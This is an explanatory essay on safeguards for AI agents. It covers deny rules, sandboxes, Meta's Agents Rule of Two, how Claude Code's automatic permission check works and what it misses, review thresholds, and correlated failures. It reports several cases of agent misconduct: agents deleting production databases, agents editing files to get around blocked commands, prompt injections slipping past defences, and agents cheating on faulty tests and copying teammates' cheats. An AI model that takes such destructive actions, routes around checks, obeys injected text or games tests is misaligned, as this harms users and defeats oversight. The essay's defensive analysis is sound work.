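Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted service account. An instruction is a weak restriction, as Jason Lemkin found when Replit's agent deleted his database during a code freeze. Users of Claude Code can instead write deny rules, which, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*, block an action in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission prompts. Vorwerck reports that engineers at Nuro use their settings to deny the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents.

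An approval prompt may not limit what a command can do once the user approves it. In manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval before its file tools read or write outside the folder where it started. But Anthropic points out that an approved command can still write anywhere the user's account can. To confine commands, the user has to turn on a sandbox, which the operating system enforces.

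Limits take work to maintain, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new ability. They also make the agent less useful. If the refund agent can open only one order at a time, it can't tell a customer which of three parcels is late. People also look for ways around restrictions that interrupt them too often. Gusto adopted Claude Code's automatic check because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards skipping permission checks altogether.

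Rollback lets an agent act before anyone has judged the action. In the tests in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval for coding agents, the software undoes any command that the checker blocks and gives the agent the reason. This works for changes to files but not for an email or a payment. For those, the shop needs a staging step, where the agent lists refunds and a separate program pays them a day later.

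An AI system needs a built-in rule for when to stop. Claude Code switches to manual approval after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running with nobody to ask, it ends the process. Pan and colleagues suggest making the response more drastic as the risk grows, starting with extra logging, then pausing, asking a person, blocking the action and finally isolating the whole system. They also count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person.

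The system must also be harmless once it has stopped. Waymo's cars stopped when they were unsure, and one held up an ambulance. The refund agent should stop between payments rather than halfway through one, and its unanswered mail should go to someone who will read it.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Prompt injection, in which hostile text redirects an agent, still has no complete fix. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore limits what a hijacked agent could do. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse these attacks, an agent should have at most two of the following properties in one session:

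- *A:* it processes untrusted input, such as email from strangers.
- *B:* it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- *C:* it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, either by a person who approves its actions or by another reliable means of validation.

The reasoning is that an attacker who wants to steal data has to get hostile text into the agent, reach something worth taking, and send it out. Removing any one property breaks the chain. The refund agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders, and sends replies and money. The shop could redesign it in different ways:

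- *Without A*, customers fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a list, so the agent never reads free text.
- *Without B*, the agent answers general questions about returns but can't open orders or reach the payment tool.
- *Without C*, the agent prepares refunds and replies, and someone or something else releases them.

The form keeps refunds automatic but will annoy any customer whose problem isn't on the list. The safety of the version without C depends on whatever releases the refunds. Meta counts human approval of a draft as removing C, but admits that a user may confirm a warning blindly. This is a large exception, given that testers in Anthropic's experiment let most dangerous commands through. A simple program would be a better check if it released a refund only when the order exists, the amount matches and the money goes back to the original card.

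An agent can also change its properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to anything sensitive, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

#### Willison's objection

The rule builds on *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), in which the programmer Simon Willison warned against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. His warning covers only data theft, and Meta broadened it to include agents that change things.

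Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the broader rule but objected that it permits a harmful pair, since an agent that reads untrusted input and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Suppose the shop has a second agent that reads suppliers' emails and updates the public product pages. It has no access to private data, but a hostile email could make it publish a fraudster's bank details for customers' payments.

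Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. On that reading, an agent without B can act only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sandbox. Meta also changed its label for the permitted pairs from "safe" to "lower risk".

This answers the objection, but it makes the rule depend heavily on the word "sensitive". On Ayzenberg's reading, the shop's product pages are a sensitive system, so the agent that edits them has all three properties. A developer who takes B to mean private data would approve the agent. The rule also does not cover ordinary mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine task, with no hostile text involved as far as the reports show.

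Willison still considered the rule the best practical advice because filters had done so badly. He describes research in which 14 authors, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods that adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the 12 had originally been reported to stop almost every attack.

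### How Claude Code's automatic check works

Meta's rule allows for a reliable check that isn't a person, and the automatic check in Claude Code, called auto mode, is a well-documented candidate. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in this mode on every plan. Anthropic describes how it worked when it was introduced:

1. *Screening what comes in.* A probe scans files, web pages and command output before the agent reads them. If something looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning.
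2. *Sorting the actions.* Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead unchecked. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere go to a separate model.
3. *A quick verdict.* The model answers yes or no without reasoning, and leans towards blocking. Most actions pass at this stage.
4. *A slower verdict.* If the quick answer is to block, the model looks at the same action again and reasons about it first. In Anthropic's first tests, this reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent.
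5. *A refusal with a reason.* The agent learns why the check blocked the action and looks for a safer way to continue.

The checking model has more than 20 rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or switching off logs. It treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorise deleting a batch of branches that the agent picked.

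The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations because a persuasive one could get a bad action approved, and the tool output because it may contain hostile text. The drawback is that if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 4127, the checking model can't determine whose job that is.

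Anthropic has since added "hard denies", a category of actions that the check should never approve, even at the user's request. The category includes sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This change moves the most damaging actions from the fifth row of the table towards the first.

### What the check catches and misses

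Anthropic first tested the check on 52 harmful actions that agents had attempted in its own employees' sessions. The check missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

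Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent test of this early version. They wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the limits were not. In one, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, and some of the files belong to a colleague. In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same requests to test a newer version in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*.

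| Test | Harmful or unauthorised actions missed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version, real sessions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, early version, all actions | 81% | Not given |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions that reached the checking model | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, newer version | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, same actions with the limits stated | 8% | 2% |

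Ji and colleagues stress that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because unclear limits are much rarer in ordinary work than in their test. Part of the 81 per cent came from the sorting step, which lets edits inside the project skip the checking model. These edits made up almost 37 per cent of the actions that changed something. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often edited the underlying files instead and achieved the same effect. Blocking a command therefore removes an ability only if the agent has no other way to get the same result.

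Yang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's Codex, which missed 93 per cent of unauthorised actions, and Alibaba's Qwen Code, which missed 80 per cent. Giving these two a stronger checking model didn't help. The main cause was missing information, because 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool output. A careful person with the same information could not have known about those limits either.

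Adding a single statement, for example that the agent may delete only the user's own files in the test environment, made the check far more accurate. Giving the agents the statement from the start helped even more. In 384 new runs, none of the three agents attempted an unauthorised action, and the share of tasks that Claude Code finished correctly rose from 25 to 94 per cent. The researchers took the statements from the answer key, which made them complete. Users' own statements would leave things out, and the study didn't test how much that matters.

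The checkers missed some errors because they didn't have enough information. In a comparison across nine models, checkers that knew the limits but couldn't see the tool output missed 60 per cent of unauthorised job cancellations, compared with 4 per cent when they could see it. Anthropic withholds that output to keep hostile text away from the checker, but this also makes unauthorised actions harder to catch. Giving the checker a few fixed facts, such as the job's owner, might avoid most of this conflict.

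#### Results from real use and from attacks

In August 2026, Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

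This is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often, perhaps because they were longer, serious harm would be equally common per session in both modes. Anthropic doesn't say how often each kind of session was flagged.

Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7 per cent of the attacks on average, down from 12 per cent. That average includes attacks that Apollo had shown to Anthropic, but the improvement wasn't limited to those. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

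In a third test, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded with permission checks switched off, so most of the protection came from the models' own robustness rather than from the check. Because the ten repeats of each attack are not independent, the 3/*n* rule should count only the 72 different attacks, which gives an upper limit of about 4 per cent on the success rate of new attacks of the same kind. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher's attack from outside this set succeeded later that month in most of a small number of runs.

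In August, Willison accepted that the check is better than asking people to approve everything, but he wanted more independent confirmation. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand, even though its own testers blocked few dangerous commands. These are a few important changes that an engineer expects and understands, whereas the testers clicked through dozens of prompts about code that wasn't theirs. The advice makes sense only if the engineer reviews far more carefully than the testers did.

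### When should a system call a person?

If people review only some actions, the system needs a rule for choosing them. The formula for residual risk provides one. Let *c* be the system's confidence that an action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *d* the reviewer's catch rate and *k* the cost of a review. Assuming that a catch prevents all the harm, a review prevents an average loss of (1 − *c*) × *L* × *d*. The system should call a person when

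(1 − *c*) × *L* × *d* > *k*

Suppose a wrong refund costs €200, the clerk catches 80 per cent of wrong refunds and each review costs €5. At a confidence of 0.97, a review prevents 0.03 × 200 × 0.8 = €4.80, which is less than it costs, so the refund goes out. At 0.95 it prevents €8, so the clerk should look. The dividing line is 1 − *k*/(*L* × *d*), and it rises quickly with the loss:

| Loss if wrong | Review if confidence is below |
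|---|---|
| €20 | 69% |
| €200 | 96.9% |
| €2,000 | 99.7% |
| €20,000 | 99.97% |

When a reviewer catches fewer errors, the system should set a lower confidence threshold for requesting a review. If the clerk caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the system should ask them to check a €200 refund only when its confidence is below 82 per cent. A refund at 90 per cent confidence is as risky as before, but reviewing it would now cost more than it saves on average.

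The rule also compares only two options, reviewing an action and letting it through. At a confidence of 0.97, an action that could lose €20,000 has an expected loss of €600 without a review and €120 with a good one. If the shop gains €50 from the action, both options lose money on average, so the system should refuse.

#### When the confidence is wrong

The rule fails if the system is overconfident. Suppose it reports 99 per cent confidence in refunds that are right only 90 per cent of the time. The estimated value of a review is then €1.60 instead of the true €16, so the shop skips it and loses an average of €20 per refund. Reviewing every refund would have cut this to €9, including the clerk's time.

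A system's confidence can also be right on average and still be useless for choosing which cases to review. Suppose it reports 97 per cent for each of 100 refunds, and exactly three are wrong, all among ten unusual requests. Each refund then falls just short of the threshold for review, so the clerk checks none and the shop loses €600. If the system instead reported 70 per cent for the ten unusual requests and nearly 100 per cent for the rest, the clerk would review those ten for €50 and catch 80 per cent of the errors on average, reducing the expected cost to €170.

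Pan and colleagues call these two properties calibration and discrimination, and note that a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Rabanser and colleagues found this gap in recent agents on one of their two benchmarks. An attacker makes the problem worse, because a hijacked agent may report high confidence in the action the attacker wants.

The shop can test the scores by having the clerk recheck a random sample of the refunds that went out unreviewed. To support a claim of 99.7 per cent, the clerk would have to recheck about 1,000 and find no errors. For severe losses, a safer rule is to review or refuse every action of a certain type or above a certain amount, regardless of confidence.

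### When AI systems fail together

A second AI system can check far more actions than a person can, but it adds little if it misses the same failures as the first.

Using models from different companies doesn't always help. Yang and colleagues compared nine models from several developers, and all of them missed many unauthorised actions when they hadn't been told the limits. Pan and colleagues make the general point that a further stage that adds no new information only reprocesses the same evidence and may lose details.

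Delegation can hide information in the same way. When one agent hands a task to another, the second agent's instructions come from the first, so a checker that watches only the second agent will treat the task as authorised. Claude Code therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the task can still be compared with the user's original request.

#### Cheating that spreads

AI agents that work together can also pick up failures from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests wrongly rejected every correct solution. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to pass the test, and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. In teams, each agent could see its teammates' earlier code and whether an automatic check had accepted it.

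Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7 per cent cheated when working alone, and 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Multiplying their individual failure rates is therefore very misleading. If three agents each cheated independently 7 per cent of the time, all three would cheat in about one case in 3,000. If each agent instead saw the previous agent's accepted work, all three would cheat in about one case in 16 (0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94). A company that assumed independence and trusted the three agents' answers when they agreed would be wrong about 180 times as often as it expected.

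In another experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer used the same model as the workers, yet it approved only one of 172 cheats. A reviewer can therefore catch cheating by agents that share its model, at least when its only task is to look for violations. But catching cheats didn't stop later agents from trying. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated too.

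The timing of a warning also mattered. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 per cent of agents cheated if a teammate's cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent if the record showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and ensuring that warnings arrive before acceptance. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Deleting rejected work from the shared record might reduce copying further, but Vaid hasn't tested this.

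All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the experiments used one model, so the rates may not apply to refunds. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a developer can't assume that a model will resist copying cheats in every setting.

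For the shop, the equivalent of a hidden test is evidence that none of its agents can see or change. A program that compares payments with the bank statement can't copy mistakes from the agents' notes, because it doesn't read them. But it will miss a refund that matches an order and breaks the returns policy. Someone has to write that policy down before any checker, human or automatic, can apply it.
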